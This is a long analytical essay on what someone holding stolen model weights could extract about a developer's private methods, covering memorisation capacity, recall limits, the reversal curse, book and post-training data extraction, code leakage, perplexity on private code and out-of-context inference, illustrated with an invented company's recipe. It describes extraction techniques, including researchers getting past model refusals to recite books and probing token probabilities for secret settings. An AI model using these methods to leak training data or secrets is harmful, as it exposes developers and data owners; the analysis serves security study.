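Architecture doesn't account for most of AI progress, which limits what a thief gains by reading it from the weights. Researchers usually measure progress by how much less computing power a developer needs to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that training became about 20,000 times as efficient over nine years, with the transformer contributing a factor of about 7. Because such gains multiply, the transformer's share is log 7 ÷ log 20,000, or about 20%.

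Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute a much larger share of the progress to the transformer. They trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, an older design, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times the LSTM's efficiency at one level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Extending this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a gain of 352 times, out of a total gain of 3,360 times, or 72% on the same logarithmic scale.

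A better balance between model size and data size accounts for another 16%. Most of the other changes tested, including newer activation functions and position encodings, gave gains of less than 2x each.

The 72% depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a reply that quotes figures from an earlier version of the paper, finds the main idea persuasive but objects to extrapolating the results over five orders of magnitude. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% in each direction, the two largest changes still made up most of the gain.

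The transformer has been public since 2017, so a thief would learn little from it today, even if it accounts for a very large share of past gains. The relevant gains are the ones that competitors don't yet have. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, estimates the total gain from all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, at perhaps 10 times. Some of those improvements would be visible in a weight file, but others, such as a better optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), generally wouldn't be.

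Better data may have contributed more. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that it has improved efficiency far more than most recent changes to architecture and optimizers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer model recipes. All their recipes were for transformers, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain from switching to transformers, which dominates Gundlach and colleagues' results.

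Patel and Han's experiments were small too, and they suspect that data quality matters less for large models. They also think that many architectural changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit their measure would miss. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test datasets. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than an earlier estimate of 22,000, and Fogelson has since written that they don't claim data must account for the difference.

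A comparison in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) shows how much a model's performance can change without affecting the shapes in its weight file. Nvidia trained models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens each from different public datasets. Their average scores on ten tests ranged from 53.2 to 60.1, a larger spread than the gain from the architectural change the paper proposes.

Private methods seem to matter. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that growth in computing drove most of the progress at the frontier, but that developers' own techniques led to up to 61-fold differences in the computing needed for a given capability. The study covers only models without reasoning training, so it misses much of the recent progress from reinforcement learning. Leading developers mostly use some form of transformer, so a good part of these differences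 probably comes from data and training methods, which are hardest to infer from a weight file.

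## How much of what it read in training can a model be asked for?

Suppose the invented company trained its research model on the memo that states its recipe. The model may have stored the 45% share of code, in the sense that it would correctly predict "45%" if given the memo up to that point. It still might not be able to give the figure when asked by someone who hasn't seen the memo. Reproducing the whole memo word for word is a third, separate ability. A thief mainly needs the model to answer the question, and could do without the exact wording.

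### How much a model can store

In a 2024 part of the series *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much information a model can store. They invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A birth date chosen from 67,200 equally likely possibilities takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16, bits to record, and all the facts about one person take about 47. They trained models on biographies of up to 20 million such people, then used how well each model predicted the facts to calculate the least information it must have stored. This minimum was about 2 bits per weight across many model sizes and kinds of data.

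Reaching 2 bits required about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per weight.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of random tokens instead. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them better than chance by memorising them. The team measured how much the trained model helps to compress the strings:

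stored bits = bits needed to describe the strings without the model − bits needed with it

As they added more strings, this total rose until the model was full, at about 3.6 bits per weight. The models in their table of capacities all have fewer than 7 million weights, so applying the figure to a frontier model is a very long extrapolation. The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test with random labels and got only about 0.8 bits per weight.

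Even at the lowest of these estimates, a model with a trillion weights has plenty of room for research notes. One gigabyte of notes is 8 billion bits, which would fill 4 billion weights (0.4% of the model) at 2 bits per weight, or 1% of the model at 0.8 bits. The notes would probably take up less space than that, because a model already trained on English needs fewer bits to store English text. The three percentages in the invented recipe (20%, 45% and the last 10%) take about 20 bits altogether if each could be any whole number from 0 to 100.

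Storing a much larger collection word for word could be difficult. At roughly four bytes per token, the 23.1 billion tokens that Nvidia gathered for its chip-design models would be about 92 gigabytes. Uncompressed, they would fill 37% of the capacity of a trillion-weight model at 2 bits per weight. But the facts a thief would care about take up far less space than the documents that contain them.

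A bigger concern is that other text crowds out the facts. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Putting the same marker at the start of every useful document raised that to half, apparently because the model learned which documents were worth storing. Internal documents may well already have a similar marker, such as a standard header or a file path.

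### Stored but out of reach

A model can store a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it. The clearest demonstration comes from a 2023 part of *Physics of Language Models*. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them with the same kinds of questions about the other half.

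Models trained on one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, learned the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A larger model, trained on each biography 1,350 times, did no better. Training on five biographies per person, with different wording and the sentences shuffled, raised accuracy to 96.6%.

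Varying the order of the facts seems to have mattered more than varying the wording. Five differently worded biographies with the facts in a fixed order gave 41%, while five copies of the same sentences in shuffled order gave 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. In models trained on one version of each biography, a classifier could hardly ever identify the employer until the word just before it. The model had learned to predict the employer from all the preceding facts together, and a question that gave only the person's name didn't supply them. In models trained on five shuffled versions, a classifier could identify the employer almost as soon as the name appeared.

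The memo could have the same problem. Suppose it opens with the date of a meeting and two paragraphs about a failed run before the 45% appears. A model that had seen it only in that form might need those paragraphs in its prompt to produce the number, and a thief who had them would already have the memo.

These models had seen only biographies, so the 9.7% probably overstates the difficulty for a frontier model. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing questions about half of the people into the original training raised accuracy on the others to 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Giving several biographies to some people also improved answers about those who had only one. A frontier model has already seen millions of facts in varied forms, many of them as questions and answers, so it may store a new memo in a more usable way from the start.

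### The reversal curse

The order in which a document states a fact also affects whether a model can recall it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", using 30 versions of each, all with the description before the name. Given the description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time. When the training texts had put the name first, it almost never did, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

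More paraphrases in the same order didn't help, and neither did a larger dataset. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

This could make it hard for a thief to get at a company's findings, because companies often file them under internal names. If every document says that "Project Heron" (another invented example) raises the share of code late in training, the model might explain Project Heron to anyone who asks about it by name. Unlike an employee, the thief wouldn't know the name and would have to start from the description, whereas the documents all start from the name.

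But the reversal curse is weaker than it was. Developers can reduce it by also training on text with the word order reversed, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. Newer models can often avoid it by reasoning before they answer.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text leading up to the fact and asked it to supply the missing part. They then asked four questions without that text, two of them in the reverse direction. A model had to answer all four reliably to count as knowing the fact.

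GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't directly recall 26–34% of them. When the models could reason first, the failure rate fell to 11–12%. For GPT-5, reasoning also cut the gap between forward and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

Obscure facts were hard to recall even though the models had usually stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Facts in a private memo would probably fare worse than the obscure ones, since even an obscure Wikipedia page has copies elsewhere on the web.

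### Rewriting documents so that a model can use them

Developers, like the thief, can struggle to get a model to recall what it read in training. If a lab trains a model on its notes and the model can't answer questions about them, the training has largely failed. Labs usually address this by having another model rewrite the documents in many forms, then training on the rewrites.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried this with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. They had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text, then write about how pairs and triples of them were related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original amount. They trained Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, on the new text, then gave it multiple-choice questions about the originals without access to them.

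Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Training on the original texts alone made the model slightly worse, and adding more simple paraphrases gave much smaller gains.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta (2025) let the model choose how to study each document, such as by writing a timeline, testing itself or connecting a new fact to one it had already learned. They compared this with simpler methods on obscure questions based on Wikipedia and on questions about details in companies' financial filings. Each method produced about 4 billion words of training text for a model with 8 billion weights.

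| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial filings |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 7% | 4% |
| The documents, repeated | 16% | 18% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 44% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% | 44% |
| Varied study texts | 63% | 66% |
| Varied study texts, written with the test in mind | 66% | 61% |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 66% | 85% |

The financial filings are the closer match to internal research notes, since many of the answers are exact figures in long, dry documents. The model got about two-thirds of these details right from memory. On the full set of questions about filings, many of which also required reasoning, it got 27% right from memory and 44% when given the document.

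Recall also fell substantially when the team added 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia documents to the training set. They recovered most of the loss by using a much higher learning rate and mixing in more general text. So a lab with a large archive could have trouble making all of it usable at once, but this seems fixable. *EVE* (2026), a paper on an Earth-observation model, describes using the same method to generate training text.

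A company's records probably already contain a lot of rewriting, which would explain how Nvidia got good results with lightly filtered internal records despite the findings of these experiments. The same circuit might appear in source code, a design document and several bug reports, each giving the facts in a different order.

A lab whose models can search its notes might still decide that the gain from rewriting is too small to be worth the effort. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the original Llama model scored 60.4% when it could look up the articles, and the specially trained one scored 62.6% with the same help. The case for training is stronger if the lab wants a model to draw on its past results without knowing what to search for.

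### Reciting whole books

Models can sometimes recite very long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get past this. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

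Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3%, and GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter, 4.0%. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run about $2.50. Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Each result comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the results can't be used to rank them.

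Most of the runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though the team had chosen mainly books that an earlier study found Llama 3.1 had memorised unusually well. The team recovered nothing from any model for one of its 13 books, the romance novel *The Duchess War*, or for a novel published after the models' training data ended, which it included as a check.

Further training can make a model reproduce more of what it read. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after fine-tuning, so a model can have stored much more than its ordinary answers show.

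A model's ability to recite famous books is still a poor guide to whether it can recite a memo it saw once. Pirated copies of the books appear in several common training collections, and people quote them all over the web. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model might see a very well-known fact a million times in a single pass through a large web crawl. It might see the memo once, or two to four times if the company repeated its documents as Nvidia did. The thief also doesn't know how the memo begins, so they can't prompt the model with its first sentence, as anyone can with *Harry Potter*.

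### Recovering post-training examples

Some of a developer's training material is easier to recover than a single memo. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied models whose developers had published their post-training data, which let the researchers compare the models' outputs with that data. They had the 13-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 generate a million texts, without asking for any particular example, and searched its 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each text.

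The team found hardly any copies when it compared the texts letter by letter, but at least ten times as many when it used a separate model to score how similar they were in meaning. In one case, the model being tested had reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution almost exactly, but changed four of the five answer options. It was most likely to reproduce examples that resembled material from earlier training or that appeared in several versions.

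These near-copies were good enough to train on. The team fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one fine-tuned on the real data. The two scored within 5 percentage points of each other on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, which measures how well a model follows instructions, the model trained on extracted data scored 16 points lower.

The same approach worked on a model trained by reinforcement learning, which is more surprising because that kind of training doesn't teach a model to reproduce the questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained this way on mathematics problems, repeated some of its training questions word for word. The probability it gave to some questions rose from about 1 in 100 billion before this training to 1 in 100,000 after it. A model trained on extracted questions did about as well in mathematics as one trained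 on the originals.

Barbero and colleagues' method requires more control over the model's input than customers of closed models normally have, but someone with stolen weights would have that control. The risk also applies to ordinary frontier weights, since nearly every leading model has been through post-training. Examples extracted from an internal research model might include the exercises a lab wrote to teach it to plan training runs.

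The method is much less suited to recovering the invented recipe, because a recipe that says 35% instead of 45% is wrong, while a practice question with different numbers is still good. The team could also compare each text with the real data, but a thief couldn't and would need another way to judge whether a fluent answer was true.

### What the company's choices mean for the memo

How easily a thief could get the recipe from the model depends heavily on how the company handled the memo before training. If it put one copy in the training data and nobody discussed the recipe elsewhere, the experiments suggest the thief would probably fail. The model might have stored the 45%, but would be unlikely to give it in answer to a question.

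However, a recipe that the company uses is unlikely to appear only once. Researchers would mention it in planning documents, chat messages, slides and reviews of later runs, with different wording and with the facts in different orders. This repetition has some of the same effect as deliberately rewriting the training text. The recipes that are easiest to get from a model by asking are therefore probably the ones the company relies on most, while an abandoned idea mentioned in a single note would be much harder to recover.

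The thief's chances would be best if the company deliberately rewrote its notes for training. A gigabyte of notes is roughly 250 million tokens, and the 350-fold expansion that Yang and colleagues used would turn it into about 88 billion. That is feasible, since even the midtraining of SmolLM3, a small model, used more.

Rewriting is meant to let a new employee ask, in ordinary words, how the company schedules its code data and get the right answer without knowing which memo to look for. A thief with the same weights could ask the same question and get the same answer, unless the company also trained the model to withhold it. The employee would still have the advantage of being able to check the answer against the memo.

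## Could the model reproduce its developer's private code?

A company's code may be easier to extract from a model than the company's memos. A thief is unlikely to know how a memo begins, but source files start far more predictably, often with a copyright notice and a few lines that load other files. Hundreds of files in one codebase may open almost identically, so a model trained on them would have seen those openings many times.

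Recipes also tend to be more exact in code than in prose. A memo can recommend "a lot more code near the end", but training software needs a number and a step at which to apply it. The number is usually in a configuration file or a library call (a line that runs a ready-made function with particular settings).

### What code models copy

Much of the research on copying by code models predates 2025 and covers small open models trained on public code. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2024), Yang, Zhao and colleagues had a model write 20,000 passages of 512 tokens each and searched its training data for matches. They found more than 40,000 copied snippets, about two per passage. Larger models copied more, and snippets that were common in the training data were also common in the output.

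That experiment counted whatever the model happened to copy, whereas *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2024) tested specific passages. The researchers selected training data that looked vulnerable to extraction and tried to get models to reproduce it. CodeGen-Mono, a model with 16 billion weights, reproduced 47% of it. The share for training code in general would presumably be lower, because these passages were chosen as likely to work.

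Larger models memorised more in this study too. The models reproduced passages that mainly hold data more often than ordinary program logic or documentation. A configuration file is almost entirely data, so recipes that a company keeps in such files are at greater risk of being reproduced.

*How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025), a follow-up by a team including two of the same researchers, compared models before and after fine-tuning. StarCoder2, with 15 billion weights, reproduced 54.9% of the vulnerable pretraining passages before fine-tuning and 23.5% afterwards. So later training can make earlier code harder to extract. An internal research model would probably go through post-training after training on the company's code, which might have a similar effect. But a thief could train the model further, and the experiments with copyrighted books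 suggest that this can make some memorised text extractable again.

Researchers have also tried to get passwords and personal details out of coding models. Niu and colleagues (*CodexLeaks*, 2023) wrote prompts meant to extract personal information from the model behind GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and about 8% of the prompts produced a privacy leak. Huang and colleagues (*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, 2024) removed passwords and access keys from public files and asked two commercial assistants to fill the gaps. Some of the answers were exact pieces of training data, and two were valid credentials.

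A working access key is very good evidence that the model memorized it, since nobody could guess a long random string. The 45% figure is much easier to guess by chance.

Newer models still retain some specific code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of bug fixes from open-source projects, which developers used to compare models' programming ability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives leakage of the benchmark into training data as one reason for dropping it, and describes contamination in models from three companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). But these public projects, like *Harry Potter*, are well known and have copies all over the web, unlike a configuration file that one team wrote last month.

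There don't seem to be comparable published figures for a frontier model trained on a private codebase.

### Giving away a setting without copying a file

A thief could learn a lot without recovering a complete file. The name of a setting shows something the company thought worth controlling. A function's list of inputs shows what its researchers vary from run to run. Default values, which the software uses unless someone specifies others, often record what worked in earlier experiments. The order in which a program calls its functions can show how the company arranges its training phases.

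Models can pick up this kind of knowledge from private code. Nvidia's chip-design models became much better at writing scripts for an in-house tool, which requires knowing the tool's commands but not reproducing an existing script.

For the invented recipe, suppose the thief gives the stolen model this unfinished configuration file:

```
total_steps: 1000000
stages:
  - start_step: 0
    code_share: 0.20
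  - start_step: 900000
    code_share:
```

The model continues the file by assigning a probability to each possible next token. Someone who holds the weights can read these probabilities directly, without relying on a single answer, and can compare them with those of any public model. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and treat each value as a single choice):

| Next value | Public model | Stolen research model |
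|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 18% | 7% |
| 0.40 | 15% | 9% |
| 0.45 | 2% | 60% |
| Anything else | 65% | 24% |

The public model spreads its probability over round numbers, as a person's guesses would. The research model gives 0.45 a much higher probability than other values, which suggests that something in its further training made that value more likely. The thief would have learned the setting even if the model couldn't reproduce the next line of the real file.

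This example makes the thief's task easier because the thief already had the right setting name and the right step. A model familiar with the company's conventions might supply both if it wrote the file from the beginning, but it could get either one wrong. The thief also has to avoid revealing the answer in the file. If the file had listed 0.55 for all other data, any competent model could have worked out 0.45 by subtraction.

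Repetition can help the model reproduce code, but it can also favour the wrong setting. Engineers often start a new run by copying the last configuration file and changing a line or two, so the unchanged lines appear hundreds of times. But the share of code varied widely across the company's 400 trial runs. If 150 of the files set it to 0.30 and only a handful set it to 0.45, the model may well produce 0.30. The thief would then get the most common setting, which isn't necessarily the best.

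Good engineering can also reduce repetition. If the company makes 0.45 the default in its training library, the number appears in one file, and all the others use it without repeating it. Developers often remove near-identical files before training, because repetition encourages memorisation and wastes computing power. A filter like that could easily treat two configuration files that differ by one number as duplicates and discard the one with the recipe.

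### How well models predict OpenAI's unseen code

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well 13 of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 predict its private code. All were tested on the same set of code, which OpenAI had held out of training. Pachocki wants AI developers to adopt this kind of measurement as a shared gauge of progress and to agree on limits based on it.

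The measure is the loss, or log-perplexity. For a text of N tokens, it is

loss in bits per token = −(1/N) × sum of log₂ p(token)

where p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, one with a probability of a quarter costs 2, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 costs about 10. Lower is better. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the chart uses natural logarithms, so its figures need dividing by 0.693 to turn them into bits.

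Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is about 1 bit per token. At this level, the geometric average of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token is roughly one half. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's passage in full.

The evaluation organisation METR fitted a trend to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In bits per token, the rate rose from about 0.03 to 0.23 a year.

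It is unclear how much the change of pace means. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the held-out set is small. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though the post doubts this. A short forum post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once.

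Per-token loss is also hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes smaller tokens spreads the same information over more of them. If a file takes 1,000 bits to predict, the loss is 1 bit per token when the file has 1,000 tokens and 0.8 when it has 1,250. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, found that tokenizer differences shifted perplexity by up to 21.6% across 19 models. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look better on a per-token score.

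Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the chart doesn't correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The change came long before February 2026, so it can't explain the recent acceleration. But if the new tokenizer packs more code into each token, the change could have hidden some earlier progress, making the contrast with the recent acceleration look sharper than it was.

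### What a low loss on private code implies

None of these figures show that the models memorised OpenAI's code. The test uses code that the models hadn't seen, so a good score has to come mostly from general skill. A model trained on millions of programs can predict closing brackets, the next use of a variable, and much of how any competent team would write a data loader.

Some evidence from open models supports this reading. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared models' base loss with their scores on a general capabilities index, and got similar results whether he measured the loss on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data. In those models at least, the ability to predict code doesn't seem very separate from the ability to predict other text. Ivanov isn't sure that his results apply to the leading closed models.

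Held-out files may also be only partly "unseen". Suppose a company held out 50 files and trained on the other 50,000 in the same codebase. The model would predict the 50 files better because it had learned the company's abbreviations, internal libraries and preferred settings from the rest. A falling loss on the held-out files could therefore reflect knowledge of these private conventions or better general skill. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how the company chose the held-out files and what else was in the training data.

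A model with an excellent average could also be hopeless at guessing the tokens a thief cares about most. In an invented example, a model predicts a 100-token configuration file at an average of 1 bit per token, or 100 bits in total. Ninety of the tokens might be names and punctuation at 0.2 bits each, which means the model gives the right token a probability of about 87%. Those tokens would account for 18 bits, leaving 82 bits for the ten tokens that are the actual settings. That is 8.2 bits each, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 300.

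A capable model can also have a high loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss, yet could still be extremely capable. A company's very odd naming habits could likewise make a strong model look weak until it had trained on some of the company's code.

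A loss figure also doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, Kaplan (2026) stresses that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A lab that used reinforcement learning to teach its model to plan training runs could have put a recipe into the weights without affecting the base model's loss.

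A company could adapt this measurement to test for memorisation. It would set aside some files at random before training on the rest, then compare:

memorisation gap = loss on the set-aside files − loss on the files used in training

Both groups would have the same conventions and difficulty, so a positive gap would mostly reflect what the model had memorized about particular files. The company could also calculate the gap for the settings alone. In the table above, the figure 0.45 takes 5.6 bits to encode with the public model and 0.7 with the research model. The 4.9-bit difference is most of the information needed to specify a whole percentage between 0 and 100.

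Even a large gap wouldn't prove that a thief could extract the settings, because the test supplies the surrounding file, which the thief may not have. But it would be more informative than anything now public.

### Coding assistants inside the company

A trained model can reveal private methods before anyone steals it. For example, a coding assistant trained on a company's whole codebase could reveal compartmentalised methods to staff who otherwise have no access to them. Compartmentalisation means giving people only the information their job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting insights, because it reduces the number of places where an insight is stored and the number of people who know all of it.

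In the invented company, perhaps only the pretraining team is allowed to see the data schedule. An engineer who maintains an unrelated testing tool asks the assistant for an example configuration file, and the assistant fills in 0.45 because such files usually contain that value. Neither has broken a rule, and the engineer may not realise that the number is secret.

An assistant that looks up files can also leak them, though their contents stay out of its weights. If it searches the codebase with broader permissions than the person using it, it may show them a file they couldn't have opened themselves. The company can fix this by limiting each search to files the user is allowed to open, and its logs may record who received what.

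Access permissions on code no longer apply once a model has trained on it. Every user queries the same weights, and nothing in them marks a particular value as belonging to one team. The company could filter the assistant's answers with separate software, but a stolen weight file wouldn't include that software. It could also train a different model for each access group, but it would lose much of the benefit of a model that has seen everything. Removing a secret after training may require going back to an earlier copy of the model and training it on data that excludes the secret.

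This complicates the distinction between weights and insights in RAND's framework. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe weights as a discrete file that a company can isolate, and insights as scattered across code, documents and people. They say a company might reasonably protect its weights much more strictly than its insights if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights. A model trained on the whole codebase partly gathers the scattered insights into that one file. This strengthens the case for strictly protecting the weights, but the company also has to count everyone who can question the model as having some access to every compartment.

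### Partial code, missing files and old versions

Code reproduced by a model is often incomplete. The model may reproduce 20 lines accurately and then continue with plausible but invented code, with nothing to mark where the change happens. Ordinary programming mistakes often cause an error message, but a wrong training setting usually just produces a worse model, perhaps after weeks of computing.

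A correct line can also mislead without the code around it. The setting `code_share: 0.45` might count tokens or whole documents, depending on a function in another file. If it counts documents, and the company's code files are on average half as long as its other texts, code makes up only about 29% of the tokens (0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 2 × 0.55)). A thief who made code 45% of the tokens would be using a different recipe. The setting might also refer to a dataset that the company spent years filtering and the thief doesn't have.

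The stolen model could write replacements for missing functions, and current models program well enough that the result would probably run. But wherever the model hadn't memorized the original code, it would generate its own version, so working code wouldn't prove that the thief had recovered the company's method. Someone who copied the code repository itself wouldn't have this problem.

Old versions of the code are harder for a thief to deal with. A codebase changes every day, and the training data may include many revisions of the same file, as well as abandoned branches. If the company set the share of code late in training to 30% for two years and switched to 45% three months before it collected the data, most of the files would contain the old figure. The thief could then recover the 30% setting exactly, even though the company had already replaced it.

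## Could the model work out a recipe that no training document states?

Suppose the invented company trained its model on the 400 experiment logs but left out the memo and the configuration file. The model could then learn the recipe only by inferring it from the results of many runs.

Models can work out simple facts that no training document states, such as the identity of an unnamed city. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether they can work out a recipe from research logs with the conclusions removed.

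### Working out which city is City 50337

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses the term out-of-context reasoning for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires reasoning, but none of that reasoning appears in its context window. In the inductive kind, no training document states a particular fact but many imply it, and the model infers the fact and can state it without seeing those documents again.

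Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on facts about Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, replacing each city's name with a made-up one such as City 50337. No training example identified the cities; each gave only the distance or compass direction between one of them and another place, such as the 11,800 km from City 50337 to Santiago.

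That distance puts City 50337 on a circle around Santiago. A distance from a second city narrows this to at most two points, and a third usually rules out one of them. The team added random errors of up to 200 km and left out known cities within 2,000 km of the unknown one, so that no single example could reveal its location. The model saw about 5,000 examples for each place.

The team then asked the model which city City 50337 was, with no examples in the prompt and without letting it write out its reasoning. The model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred. When it had to pick a common food in City 50337 from five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57%.

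GPT-3.5 had already learned in pretraining roughly where Paris is. Treating City 50337 as Paris would reduce its error on thousands of examples at once, so training would tend to move the weights toward doing so. Evans suggests that in such cases the model does some of the reasoning during training, as it finds a way to compress the data.

The set-up also made the task easier. In both training and testing, the prompt told the model that it worked for a GPS company that gives real cities coded names. The team also chose famous cities on purpose, because when the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Similarly, if a company's secret method is unusual, the model may instead infer the well-known public method that most resembles it.

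### Where it worked and where it failed

Treutlein and colleagues designed five tasks of this kind. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Task | Each training example | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction between a coded city and another place | Which real city it is | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Beat chance on which side a coin favoured, but couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones |
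| Functions | One input and output of a function with a random name | The formula | Wrote correct formulas for most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no function name | Which two of five formulas produced the data | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | The value of each one | Gave the right values a probability of 80% |

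The baselines accounted for lucky guesses. A model that often answers "x + 14" to any question about a function will sometimes be right by chance, so the team compared how often the model gave that formula for the right function with how often it did so for the others. For multiple-choice questions about cities, they compared the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 beat the baselines in all five tasks.

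The model was erratic with exact numbers, which matters for a thief who wants the 45% figure. It gave the right formula for x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of having learned x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it had learned that the function adds a constant but not which constant. In a separate test, though, it could state functions that added constants as large as 883. It did poorly on formulas with two parts, such as 3x + 2.

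The coin task is the most like experimental research because each result is partly chance. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. When asked which kind of coin they had been trained on, all the models favored 80%, but those trained on 80% coins favored it more strongly. The team could use this difference to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. A thief would have only one stolen model and nothing to compare it with. The models also exaggerated the bias, predicting heads more than 90% of the time after training on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time.

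GPT-3.5 did better on average in every task when it was trained on the examples than when it was shown up to 200 of them in its prompt. With the examples in the prompt, it essentially failed on cities, coins and parity, and going from 10 examples to 200 hardly helped. But the team had picked tasks that would show what training could do, and they didn't let the model write out any reasoning about the examples. A current model with all 400 logs in its prompt could write a program to fit a curve to them. That would help the company's own researchers, but a thief who took only the weights wouldn't have the logs.

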